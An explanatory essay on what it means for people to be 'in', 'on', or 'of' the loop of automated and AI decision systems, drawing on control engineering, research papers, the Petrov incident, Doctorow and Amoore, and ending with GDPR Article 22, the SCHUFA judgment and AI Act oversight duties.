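# Being "in the loop" and "of the loop": human oversight of AI systems and independent judgement inside them

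## What does it mean for a person to be "in the loop"?

A human in the loop is a person who acts or gives approval as a step in an automated process, before its result takes effect. The term developed around machines such as aircraft and remotely operated vehicles, and is now also used where artificial intelligence (AI) helps make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a hospital bed. Companies and lawmakers mostly use it to reassure people that someone will check the machine's output in case it is wrong. The value of this check depends on what the reviewer can see, how long they have, what their answer changes and whether they still judge for themselves. A person can remain the reviewer while the system sets their goals, evidence, options and pace. Such a person is "of the loop", a phrase with no settled technical use.

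Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applications. The model rates one applicant as a poor risk and recommends refusal, but the bank sends no letter until a loan officer clicks "confirm" or "reject" on her screen. This puts her in the loop, even if she doesn't read the file or the bank wouldn't let her lend against the model's advice.

### Control loops and supervisory control

In engineering, a control loop is a literal circuit that takes measurements, acts on them, and then measures the effects. Cruise control in a car is a simple example. A sensor measures the car's speed, a controller compares it with the speed the driver has set and works out a correction, and an actuator opens or closes the throttle. The car's speed changes, the sensor measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats. The link from the car's motion back to the sensor is the return path. A boiler on a timer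 has no return path, so it heats the house for an hour however warm the rooms are. Engineers call the cruise control a closed loop and the boiler an open one. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter of an online textbook on feedback, treats the cycle of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of control.

People enter the control loop in what engineers call supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, define it strictly: one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its sensors and effectors. The name comes from an analogy with a manager, who gives general directions that staff turn into detailed actions and then receives a summary of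 the results.

In an example program from the 1970s, for a remote manipulator arm of the kind meant for undersea work, an operator and a computer shared the job of unscrewing a nut, and the operator was literally part of the loop. The operator placed the gripper on the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The computer then turned the gripper half a turn, pulled, and read the force. A high reading meant that the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing "stop".

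Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a broader sense, in which the computer only condenses data into displays or breaks commands down into detailed steps, without immediate feedback. They note that the supervisor always sees and acts through the computer, and so may not know whether it is running open-loop or closed-loop.

In their account, a supervisor's work has five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience in order to plan better. Feedback is quick within monitoring and slow between learning and the next plan. *Human control of AI systems* describes the supervision of AI with nearly the same five steps. The loan officer does only part of this work. Other people planned the lending policy and instructed the model. She monitors and intervenes one file at a time, and unless the bank tells her which borrowers repaid,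 she has little to learn from.

### What happens if the person does nothing?

In most arrangements, whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on what happens if they do nothing. The bank could set up the same model and officer in any of these ways.

| Arrangement at the bank | If the officer does nothing | Term |
|---|---|---|
| No letter goes out until the officer confirms | The application waits | In the loop |
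| The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it | The applicant gets a refusal | On the loop |
| The refusal goes out at once, and no one can stop or reverse it | The applicant gets a refusal | Out of the loop |

Baum and Laux (2026) define being in the loop causally in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop of a decision process when the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop when the process always produces a decision if no outsider steps in, but the person could intervene to block, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

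The same line appears in a much older scale, the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out in 1978. Later writers have reworded the levels many times. In the version that *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) gives, the computer at the fifth level carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the sixth it allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Both can appear on a screen as a recommendation with a button beside it. But if the officer falls behind, applicants have to wait at the fifth level, while at the sixth refusals go out before she has read them.

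*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) recommends a human in the loop for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. It places the human on the loop where people may be too slow to approve each action, and out of the loop where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

Published labels follow no common rule, which is a good reason to apply the test and ignore the name. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) describes a hospital model that assesses whether a patient is eligible for emergency care. A nurse must approve or override the assessment before anyone acts. This makes the nurse's review a gate, but the guide calls the arrangement "human-over-the-loop". The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists automated credit decisions under "human-on-the-loop",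 provided that people can override them afterwards, which may be too late for an applicant who needed the money sooner.

The answer also depends on the process in question. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, but for braking can at most adjust the settings beforehand.

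Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop does not determine how much control they have. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, and blames the ten levels of automation for spreading the belief that more automation always reduces human control. A surgical robot is highly automated and lets the surgeon cut more precisely than before. An airbag is also highly automated, but it rightly gives the driver no control. A person at an approval gate can likewise have very little control if their only information is the machine's own recommendation.

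### Teaching a model and reviewing its decisions

Machine-learning researchers use "human in the loop" to mean something different. In active learning, a model selects the examples it is least certain about for people to label, so that it can improve with less data. In machine teaching, experts in a subject guide a model towards what they know. Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists use the phrase both for a worker who labels training data and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation.

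Labellers and reviewers have very different effects on the person a decision is about. A labeller shapes how the model will treat thousands of future cases but sees none of them, while a reviewer can change the result for one applicant and usually leaves the model as it was. A bank that employs two hundred labellers and no reviewers has people in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but nobody looks at its refusals before they go out. Everything that follows concerns decisions made when a system is in use.

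### The "humanwashing" argument

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that there is no loop for the loan officer to be in. They take their model of a loop from a diagram that Sheridan and his co-workers drew in 1978, in which a circuit of sensors and actuators extends to include a human operator. The operator receives information from the sensors and sends instructions back to the machine. They argue that a decision system lacks this return path, because its information comes from many places and the decision does not routinely go back to them. At the bank, the inputs might be payslips, a credit agency's records and the applicant's form, and the output is a letter. The letter does not change the inputs or how the model scores the next file.

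They accept the word "loop" in one case, training with human feedback, because that process does repeat in a cycle. But such training was never meant to provide oversight, and the systems now used to make decisions about people mostly apply a model whose training is finished.

In everyday use, to keep a colleague "in the loop" is to keep them informed, with the understanding that they will not normally need to do anything. In an information loop like this, the outcome does not depend on the person informed. The seventh of the ten levels, where the computer acts and then tells the human, is an example. In a control loop, by contrast, the information normally leads to a change in action. "Human in the loop" can mean either. A firm whose staff receive a weekly report can truthfully say it has a human in the loop, and its customers will understand that somebody controls the system. Wilson and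 colleagues call this use of language "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", because it shows a system in the best light and leaves out its drawbacks. Laws that treat a decision differently once a human has taken part give firms a further motive to use the phrase this way.

The claim about the return path holds well for a single decision but less well for a lending operation over several years. Banks learn who defaulted, and they can record their officers' overrides and retrain the model on both. This creates a kind of feedback loop, but it is slow and incomplete. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the officer's check matters most for those people. The argument applies less well to AI agents, which run a command, read the result and use it to choose the next command. They have a return path in the full engineering sense, and a person can be part of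 it.

The complaint about being informed and being in control is the stronger half of the paper, and it does not depend on the point about return paths. It leads to some questions for anyone who comes across the phrase "in the loop". Does the phrase refer to training or to decisions in use? If it refers to decisions, what effect does the person have, and what is the evidence for it? Wilson and colleagues think humanwashing is likely where the person has no evident effect. How often that is the case remains open. They argue from the existing literature, and have proposed but not yet done the surveys and workplace observation needed to count how often reviewers override a machine.

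### AI in the loop

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems described as having a "human in the loop" actually have an AI in the loop, because the human is in charge and the AI is an aid inside a human process.

They contrast two cases. In one, a video service recommends clips, and a person corrects it when it shows something unsuitable. The system takes the correction into account and then decides what to show. In the other, a physician treats a diabetic patient for a knee injury and prescribes oral steroids for the pain. An AI system suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may reply that the pain is acute and must come first, or she may say that the patient never mentioned diabetes and change the prescription. In both cases a person and a machine exchange information, but the video service makes its own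 choices, whereas the physician makes hers and could keep treating patients without the AI.

The distinction changes what a developer ought to measure. If the AI decides, its accuracy is a reasonable measure, and the designers must worry about whether the people who correct it are competent and honest. If a human decides, as when a physician uses an AI's advice, the software's accuracy matters much less than whether patients get better, and the designers must worry about whether the physician can understand the advice. Natarajan and colleagues sort tasks in several fields along these lines. In finance, they put fraud detection on the automated side, because the AI flags transactions and people confirm them, and investment advice on the human side, because an adviser decides the strategy with the help of the AI's analyses. Broad, ill-defined tasks often contain narrow, well-defined ones, which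 are the natural candidates for automation.

They use "human in the loop" more narrowly than usual, to mean a system that drives the decision while people correct it. In many cases this amounts to a person on the loop. Wilson and colleagues find the division between automation and collaboration useful, but they object to similar reversals such as "computers in the loop" because these still imply a loop and reduce many kinds of cooperation to a single scale.

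A harder problem is that authority on paper and authority in practice can differ. The loan officer may have full power to decide but never use it. One test, suggested by the physician's case, is whether lending would continue if the bank switched the model off. If the officers could assess applications themselves, only more slowly, the AI is in their loop. If the bank has kept just enough staff to click through recommendations, the model is in effect making the decisions.

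### How much does the computation depend on the person?

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) focus on computation rather than authority. They use the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. An oracle machine *T* is an ordinary computer that can also consult an outside source, called the oracle. At certain points it writes a question *w* on a special tape, and the oracle replaces the question with an answer *f*(*w*) before the machine continues. In a human-in-the-loop system, the person is the oracle, *f* represents their judgement, and *T* combined with *f* represents the whole system of human and machine.

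Some questions to the oracle have no effect on the output, so the paper calls a query "real" if the computation branches at that point and at least two different final outputs are still possible afterwards. The person may also write a stop sign on the tape, which halts the machine with no output and does not count as one of the outputs. The paper defines three classes by the number of real queries and illustrates each with a route planner.

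In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries to the person. The driver enters a start and a destination, the planner produces one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it. The machine computes a total function, so every input has a fixed output whatever the person thinks, and the person can only block that output.

In endpoint action, the machine puts exactly one real query to the human, and the answer is the output. For example, a route planner offers the fastest route, the most economical one and one with regular fuel stations, and the driver picks. Mathematicians would call this a many-one reduction, because the machine reduces the whole problem to one question for an oracle, in this case the driver.

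Involved interaction has more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling". The system asks when, what the driver needs to bring and who else is coming, and it may end by proposing the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine may consult the oracle repeatedly and base each question on earlier answers. A fixed questionnaire doesn't qualify, because twenty yes-or-no questions set beforehand are computationally equivalent to a single choice among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the two are very different for a human.

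How the scheme classifies the bank officer depends on what her "reject" button does, a detail that a job description would hardly mention. If the button only sends the file back to a queue, she can stop the refusal but cannot replace it with another decision, and she is a trivial monitor. If it grants the loan, her click is a real query and she performs an endpoint action. In both cases she is a gate in the sense of Baum and Laux, because no letter goes out without her. Saying that someone is "in the loop" therefore tells us that the process waits for that person, but not how much their answer can change.

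The classes also tend to fail differently. A trivial monitor has little to do, and so tires, defers to the machine or lacks the confidence to stop it. With endpoint action, the outcome depends on one judgement, which a confusing screen or a late notification can spoil. Involved interaction gives the person the most influence and the most chances to notice an error, which is why Chiodo and colleagues favour it for reliability. But it also makes the system's behaviour harder to predict and responsibility harder to assign. A long exchange can also look like real engagement even when none of the person's many small answers changed the result.

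The mathematics describes a design but doesn't show whether a working system matches it. A developer could build a system that asks a person questions it could just as well answer itself (the paper's example is "What is 1+1?"), or one that asks for a serious judgement and then ignores it. It is easy to show that a system includes a human but much harder to show how much it will rely on that person's judgement, and the paper offers no procedure for doing so.

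### Timing, preparation and oversight

For the applicant, when a person can step in matters as much as whether they can. Baum and Laux divide people on the loop by timing. A synchronous monitor watches the system as it runs and can change the decision at hand. An asynchronous monitor reviews logs or audits later and can only improve future decisions. Anticipatory involvement means setting limits before the system runs and revising them with experience. For example, a bank might forbid its model to refuse anyone asking for less than a certain amount without referring the case to a person. Only the synchronous monitor can help the applicant whose file is open now. An audit in June may usefully show that the model treated a whole district unfairly in March, but those applicants will already have received their decisions.

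Oversight also requires preparation. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone "systematically prepared for" watching the system and intervening, and in a position to do so, in order to reduce its risks substantially. An officer who must click "approve" on every file and does so without thinking is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. A well-trained colleague who watches from outside and steps in twice a month may protect applicants better. The taxonomy allows for this possibility, but it includes no experiments testing whether prepared monitors catch more errors than hurried approvers.

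Oversight also differs from control, although people often use the words interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe control as operational. It takes place before or during the system's work and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either belongs to policy and management or takes place after the event, and it mostly serves to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid new ones. The loan officer exercises control when she stops a refusal, while the bank's risk committee exercises oversight when it examines a sample of last quarter's refusals. Oversight prevents harm only through control, because the committee's findings help nobody until someone changes the model or the policy. Where control ends and oversight begins depends on how one defines the system. A factory line with a human inspector at the end can count as an automated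 process under outside oversight, or as one larger system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, provided that it states how the supervision is supposed to work. Common usage is looser and also counts the reviewer at the screen as part of human oversight, which does little harm as long as one asks what the reviewer and the committee can each still change.

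Often the same person has to be both gate and overseer. The loan officer processes applications, and the bank also relies on her to notice when the model goes wrong. These duties conflict. As a gate she is part of the process, and the bank will probably judge her by how many files she clears, but to oversee the process she needs distance from it and time to doubt it. Baum and Laux see some benefit in the overlap, since handling files every day keeps her familiar with the system, but they warn that she can lose the critical distance that oversight requires. They suggest placing a second overseer elsewhere in the organisation, who looks at patterns across many decisions and has no files to clear. Where that is impractical, the software can at least show the officer when her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They concede that neither measure removes the conflict.

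## What does it mean to be "of the loop"?

A person is "of the loop" when the system they work in sets their goals, evidence, options and pace, so that they can no longer use their own judgement to check it. This is a working definition, as the phrase has no settled use. The system includes both the software and the targets, rules and staffing that an organisation builds around it. Managers usually make the choices that put a reviewer in this position.

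"In" and "on" describe a person's place in a process, while "of" describes the state of their judgement, and the two can vary separately. A reviewer can have full authority over the outcome and still be of the loop if only the system's own output ever prompts her to use it. Wilson and colleagues doubt that the loop metaphor helps people understand what a particular decision requires. Adding "of" doesn't solve that problem, so the definition relies on facts an outsider can look up, such as a reviewer's targets and her minutes per case.

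"Of the loop" could also mean the opposite, that a person helped to shape the loop, much as a citizen is of a city partly by having a say in it. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) extends oversight from evaluating what AI systems produce to shaping the conditions under which they evolve. But this role already has names. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review overall performance, and other writers speak of a human "in command". There is no such label for a reviewer whose judgement has merged with the machine's. That narrower meaning also fits a much older expression, "in but not of".

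### In the world and in the university

The expression paraphrases chapter 17 of the Gospel of John, where Jesus prays for his disciples shortly before his arrest. He says they are in the world but "not of the world, even as I am not of the world". He asks God to keep them from evil, not to take them out of the world, and he sends them into it as God sent him. The Greek word translated as "of" is *ek*, which means "out of" or "from", so the phrase is about where the disciples come from and whom they answer to. They still live in the same towns and under the same rulers as everyone else.

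Stefano Harney and Fred Moten's *The Undercommons* (2013) applies the expression to the modern university, in a chapter that grew out of an earlier journal article, *The University and the Undercommons*. They accept that the university is a place of refuge, but not that it is a place of enlightenment. Their "subversive intellectual" therefore sneaks in, takes what she can, and is "in but not of" the university. It needs her teaching but doesn't want what comes with it. She finds company among the people they call the undercommons, such as adjunct lecturers and graduate students without mentors, who do much of the university's work and whom it regards as unprofessional.

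Harney and Moten also criticise academics who are openly "against" the university. They argue that such academics still recognise the university and seek its recognition, and that critical education ends up perfecting the professional education it criticises. Similarly, if staff meet monthly to suggest improvements to their office's fraud model, the model may well get better without anyone asking whether it should be used to judge these claims at all.

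John's disciples go into the world openly, on a mission, while Harney and Moten's intellectual hides and has no wish to repair the institution. A reviewer who wants fewer wrong decisions has a different purpose from the intellectual's. She is closer to Philip Agre, an AI researcher who tried to examine his field's assumptions while still doing its technical work. In both texts, though, independence relies on support from others. The disciples have God and one another, and the intellectual has the undercommons. A reviewer likewise needs some source of goals and evidence besides the system she reviews.

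### Five questions and two benefits offices

Five questions help show how far a person is "of the loop": who sets the goal, who chooses the evidence, who lists the options, who sets the pace, and whether the person can stop the process.

A hypothetical benefits office uses a model that compares claimants' bank records with their declared income and flags people who may be hiding earnings. No payment stops until a caseworker confirms the suspension, so the caseworker is in the loop. The model flags a woman who has received £300 from the same account every month since spring. The money comes from her brother, who is repaying a loan, and the office's rules don't count loan repayments as income. The same caseworker could handle this case in either of two offices.

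| Question | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Managers count cases cleared and agreement with the model | Managers want correct payments, and count a wrongful suspension as an error |
| Who chooses the evidence? | The screen shows a risk score and the deposits behind it | The caseworker can open the whole file and phone the claimant |
| Who lists the options? | "Suspend" or "return to queue" | She can also request documents, or write her own decision |
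| Who sets the pace? | A new case appears every four minutes | She divides her own time within a weekly caseload |
| Can she stop the process? | A returned case goes to a colleague with the same recommendation | Her refusal closes the case, and she can have similar flags paused |

In the first office, she sees a score of 87 out of 100 and a column of identical deposits, which is exactly how undeclared wages would look. The screen doesn't show the brother and she has no time to look for him, so she clicks "suspend". That is probably reasonable given what she can see, but any other caseworker in her position would add as little. In the second office, she phones, hears about the loan, asks for the messages in which the brother and sister agreed it, and leaves the payments running while she waits. She may still get it wrong, since the "brother" could turn out to be an employer, but her decision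 now depends on information the model didn't have.

Changing one answer on its own may do very little. If the first office gave the caseworker the whole file but still only four minutes, she would hardly open it, and an hour without the file or a telephone would only give her longer to look at the same deposits. She chose none of the five answers, and Chiodo and colleagues note that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second, and warns that approval of every decision becomes rubber-stamping when volume rises.

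Hardly any employee sets their own goals. Parliament decides who is entitled to benefits, and nobody would want the caseworker to replace the law with her personal views. The question about goals is therefore whether she can still hold the process to the law's purpose when the office's daily target conflicts with it.

The last question also distinguishes being of the loop from being powerless. Suppose the caseworker in the first office knows the family, realises that the money is a repayment, and returns the case to the queue, but a colleague confirms the suspicion ten minutes later. She has evidence of her own and uses it, so on this case she is not of the loop. She lacks authority, and more information would not help her.

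### The reverse centaur

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology critic, calls a worker in something like the first office a "reverse centaur", meaning a person who assists a machine. A "centaur" is a person whom a machine assists. He takes these terms from automation theory and uses them in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025) to explain why some people love working with AI while others find it an ordeal. He thinks those who love it mostly chose when and how to use it.

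Doctorow gives himself as an example of a centaur. He wanted to quote something from a podcast but couldn't remember which one, so he ran about thirty hours of audio through a transcription model on his laptop, searched the text and checked the quotation against the recording. His reverse centaur is a freelance writer who produced almost all of a 64-page newspaper supplement, including a summer reading list that recommended books that did not exist. The journalist Jason Koebler, who once worked on such lists as an intern, remembered three interns doing the work, supervised by an experienced journalist and backed by a fact-checking department. Nobody knows whether the freelancer's boss told him to use AI, but Doctorow argues that he needed it to finish the work and could not have checked the results properly.

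In his December 2025 speech *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, Doctorow describes a delivery driver whose van has cameras that track her eyes and mouth. She loses points for looking the wrong way or singing. He also imagines a hospital that buys AI for its radiologists. In one version, the software gives a second opinion, and the hospital accepts that each radiologist will read 98 scans a day instead of 100. In the other, the hospital fires nine in ten radiologists and has the rest approve the software's diagnoses at the software's speed. As with the two benefits offices, both versions could use the same technology. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compares someone in the second version to a hamster in a wheel.

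Being a reverse centaur and being of the loop often go together, but they are different conditions. Doctorow's distinction is about who gives the orders, so it leaves open whether a person still thinks for herself. The driver may detest the cameras and know exactly which of their rules are stupid, even though the system controls her movements. A radiologist, on the other hand, might choose her own AI tool, set her own hours and after a year accept whatever the tool suggests. Doctorow would have to call her a centaur, since he allows that people who control their tools can use them badly, but she is of the loop. Experiments are needed to find out how often judgement shifts like this with use.

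The distinction does not depend on how good the machine is. *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), an interview about Doctorow's book of the same name, presents him as more concerned with the new arrangements of work than with what AI can do. Even if the cameras never made a mistake, the driver would have no more say over her route. The review *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* finds the book strongest on who controls today's AI, and weakest where Doctorow treats that analysis as evidence against catastrophic risk. That seems right, and his analysis of control is useful without the argument about risk.

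### Stanislav Petrov's night shift

The usual example of someone who kept their own judgement when nearly every answer to the five questions was bad is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. The US National Park Service notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before, and relations with the United States were very tense.

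Petrov described the night thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. In the early hours a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then three more, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov's job was to register launches and report them to the country's leaders. No rule limited how long he could think first, but he knew that every second he took left those leaders less time to respond. He had a direct line to his commanders, but for a while he could not move. According to a news story in the National Security Archive, drawing on his interview with *The Washington Post*, another officer shouted at him to stay calm and do his job.

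He had several reasons to doubt the alert. A separate group of radar operators told him they had registered no missiles. RFE/RL reports that the ground radars still showed nothing minutes later, and that he did not fully trust the launch-detection system, which was new. He also expected anyone starting a nuclear war to launch many more missiles than the five in the alert. Finally, a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer confirmed it, and he wasn't sure a real one could have passed them all under the conditions that night.

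None of this was conclusive, and under the protocol Petrov had to set aside the most important part, the radar operators' reports. They were treated as a support service, and he was required to decide from the computer's readings. By his own account, he rang the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though popular versions often say he told nobody. After 23 minutes, nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The Man who Saved the World* explains that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

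A few days later his superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook. He said nothing in public for ten years because he thought the failure was shameful for the army. WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) recounts that the Soviet authorities never honoured him, and that the West learned of the episode from a general's memoirs in the 1990s. He later received international prizes, and died in 2017.

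Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) presents Petrov as a "human in the loop". That is uncertain, because the system probably also passed its alarms up the chain of command automatically, without waiting for him. But he was clearly not of the loop that night, because he used radar reports and his own idea of what an attack would look like, even though the army had set his goal, his official evidence and in effect his pace.

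Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war. Several levels of command above him would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces at the time were meant mainly to survive a first strike and then retaliate, so a launch based on the satellite warning alone was unlikely. The good outcome also doesn't show that he judged well. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50–50, and WGBH reports that he always credited gut feeling more than logic. An officer with the same gut feeling during a real attack would have misled his commanders and would not be considered a model of human oversight.

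Petrov's case shows that a person under extreme pressure can disagree with a machine, but we can't infer from one case how many officers would have done the same. Petrov was the only one on his team with a civilian education. The others were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and he believed that any of them would have passed the alarm on as real. If he was right, the arrangement normally produced officers who were of the loop, and that night's result depended on who was on duty.

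### Louise Amoore's objection

The argument so far assumes that a person can get far enough away from a system to judge it. Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, disputes this in her book *Cloud Ethics* (2020). Her objection is the most serious challenge to the idea that someone can be in a loop but not of it.

Some of Amoore's evidence comes from surgeons learning to operate with robots. In the UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Cloud Ethics*, a public conversation about the book, she recalls that they kept saying "we". When she asked whether they meant the surgical team, they said they meant the robot too. Its wrist turned in ways that let them reach parts of a patient they could not reach before, which changed their sense of their own bodies. Amoore sees similar changes in border guards using risk scores and radiologists using image recognition. Jeffery (2021), in a review of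 the book, quotes her name for the result, a "composite form of being", in which no one can trace a decision to the human alone or the machine alone.

The machine's side of the composite also includes many people. When a police force uses a model to help decide whether to keep someone in custody, the model contains traces of tens or hundreds of thousands of earlier decisions about other people. Asking for "a human" in this loop overlooks the humans already there. Amoore also asks which humans people mean, and cites the feminist scholar Donna Haraway's point that the supposedly universal human in control has usually been a small and privileged group.

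For a reviewer, the most damaging part of the argument is about standards. In her reply to the commentaries in *Cloud Ethics*, Dwyer and O'Grady's forum on the book, Amoore argues that algorithms generate new thresholds of good and bad, normal and anomalous. A caseworker who has learned from years of flags what a suspicious deposit looks like cannot use that sense to check the flags. Amoore concludes that none of us can stand outside the algorithm to judge it.

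Emily Gilbert, a geographer at the University of Toronto, asks in the forum whether this avoids holding anyone to account for what algorithms do. The worry is fair, because if every decision belongs to a composite, the office that suspends the wrong claimant has a ready excuse. Amoore replies that she wants more places to ask for an account, not to abolish accounts. Neither people nor algorithms can explain themselves completely, but one can demand partial explanations at many points. For example, one could ask why the police set the threshold for a face match where they did, and what else they could have done with a score just below it. This answers part of the worry by identifying more people to question, but it leaves open which of them must put things right.

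### Independence by degrees

Amoore is right that no position is completely outside the loop. Even in the second benefits office, the caseworker reads bank records that other software produced and follows rules she learned from the people who bought the model. Being "not of the loop" therefore can't require freedom from all such influence, because nobody would qualify.

A useful check requires much less than that. Suppose the model wrongly recommends suspension for *M* claimants. The caseworker follows it without looking in a share *r* of those cases. She examines the rest, and misses the mistake in a share *u* of the cases she examines. The number of people who wrongly lose their money is then

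*M* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *u*].

Of 100 wrong recommendations, a caseworker who never examines the cases (*r* = 1) lets all 100 through. If she examines every case and misses a fifth of the mistakes, 20 get through. If she examines only half the cases and misses the same share of the mistakes in them, 60 get through. Forty people then keep their payments because of her, even though she is far from independent.

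Amoore's objection applies to *u* in the formula. More time per case lowers *r*, but it does little to lower *u* if the caseworker has learned what fraud looks like from the model's flags. She could examine every case carefully and still miss 70 of every 100 mistakes, because she and the model are wrong about the same people. To lower *u*, she needs evidence or training that does not share the model's faults. Her overall error rate is a poor guide to *u*, which depends on how often she is wrong in the cases where the model is wrong.

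Petrov's radar operators illustrate this. They belonged to the same Soviet warning effort as the satellites and served the same commanders. Their independence was narrow, but it covered the error that had occurred, because the sunlight on clouds that triggered the satellite's false alarm does not produce a missile track on radar.

So "not of the loop" still makes sense as a comparison, made about a particular person and a particular kind of mistake. The question is whether the person could have reached a different answer for a reason that the system did not supply. The caseworker in the first office, faced with the brother's repayments, normally could not. She could in the rare case where she knows the family, so whether she is of the loop can change from one case to the next.

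The comparison assumes that everyone agrees on what a mistake is. Suspending a woman whose brother is repaying a loan is a mistake under the office's own rules, and a good reviewer can catch it. But if the office decides that regular gifts from relatives count as income, a reviewer who applies that rule perfectly will find nothing to correct. Amoore herself is interested in people who refuse to let an algorithm infer their future at all, and in that context she has written about British students in 2020, when an algorithm determined school exam results. The students were not reviewers and had no power to override individual results. They objected to the use of such a calculation to decide their grades, and a reviewer who checked each grade against the formula could have found every one correct.

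## What do laws require of the person in the loop, and who is blamed when review fails?

The privacy laws of the European Union and the United Kingdom give people extra rights when no human took part in a decision about them, so an organisation can avoid duties by adding a reviewer. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of certain systems and lists what the overseer must be able to do. None of these laws specifies how long a reviewer must spend on a case.

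### GDPR Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let people reach a human, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include safeguards.

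If a loan officer confirms each refusal before it goes out, that can take the decision outside Article 22, because it no longer rests "solely" on the machine. If the bank instead sends refusals automatically under one of the exceptions, the applicant can ask for a person to review the decision afterwards. This later reviewer may well be more useful, because she starts from the applicant's objection, which is evidence the model didn't supply, while the loan officer may see only a score.

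European data protection regulators decided early that a company cannot escape Article 22 by paying someone to click, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Their guidelines, which the Dutch authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes, state that a company cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) notes that Uber had built its own system, and that the duty is the same whether a company builds its software or buys it.

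### Who decides when a bank buys its scores?

Many lenders get credit scores from an outside agency. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to determine whether the lender or the agency makes the decision. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay by placing them in a group of people with similar characteristics.

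A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. On that view, nobody owed OQ an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

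The court disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The court held that when a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is already an automated decision under Article 22. It reasoned that treating the calculation as mere preparation would risk circumvention of the article. It also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

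It is less clear how far the judgment reaches. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave, and other lenders may use scores differently. The court was also concerned with a gap in legal protection when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision, so the judgment doesn't directly settle the case of a bank that runs its own model and has its own officer confirm the results. It is still a reason to ask how often the final decision follows the score. If a bank's officers agree with the model 99 times in 100, the bank should be able to explain why, although careful officers with an excellent model might produce the same figure. Someone would have to look at the cases in which the model was wrong to tell whether the officers were reviewing its results carefully.

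### The AI Act's oversight duties

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, job applicants or eligibility for public benefits. Apart from some minor supporting tasks, this applies even if the system only advises and a human makes the final decision.

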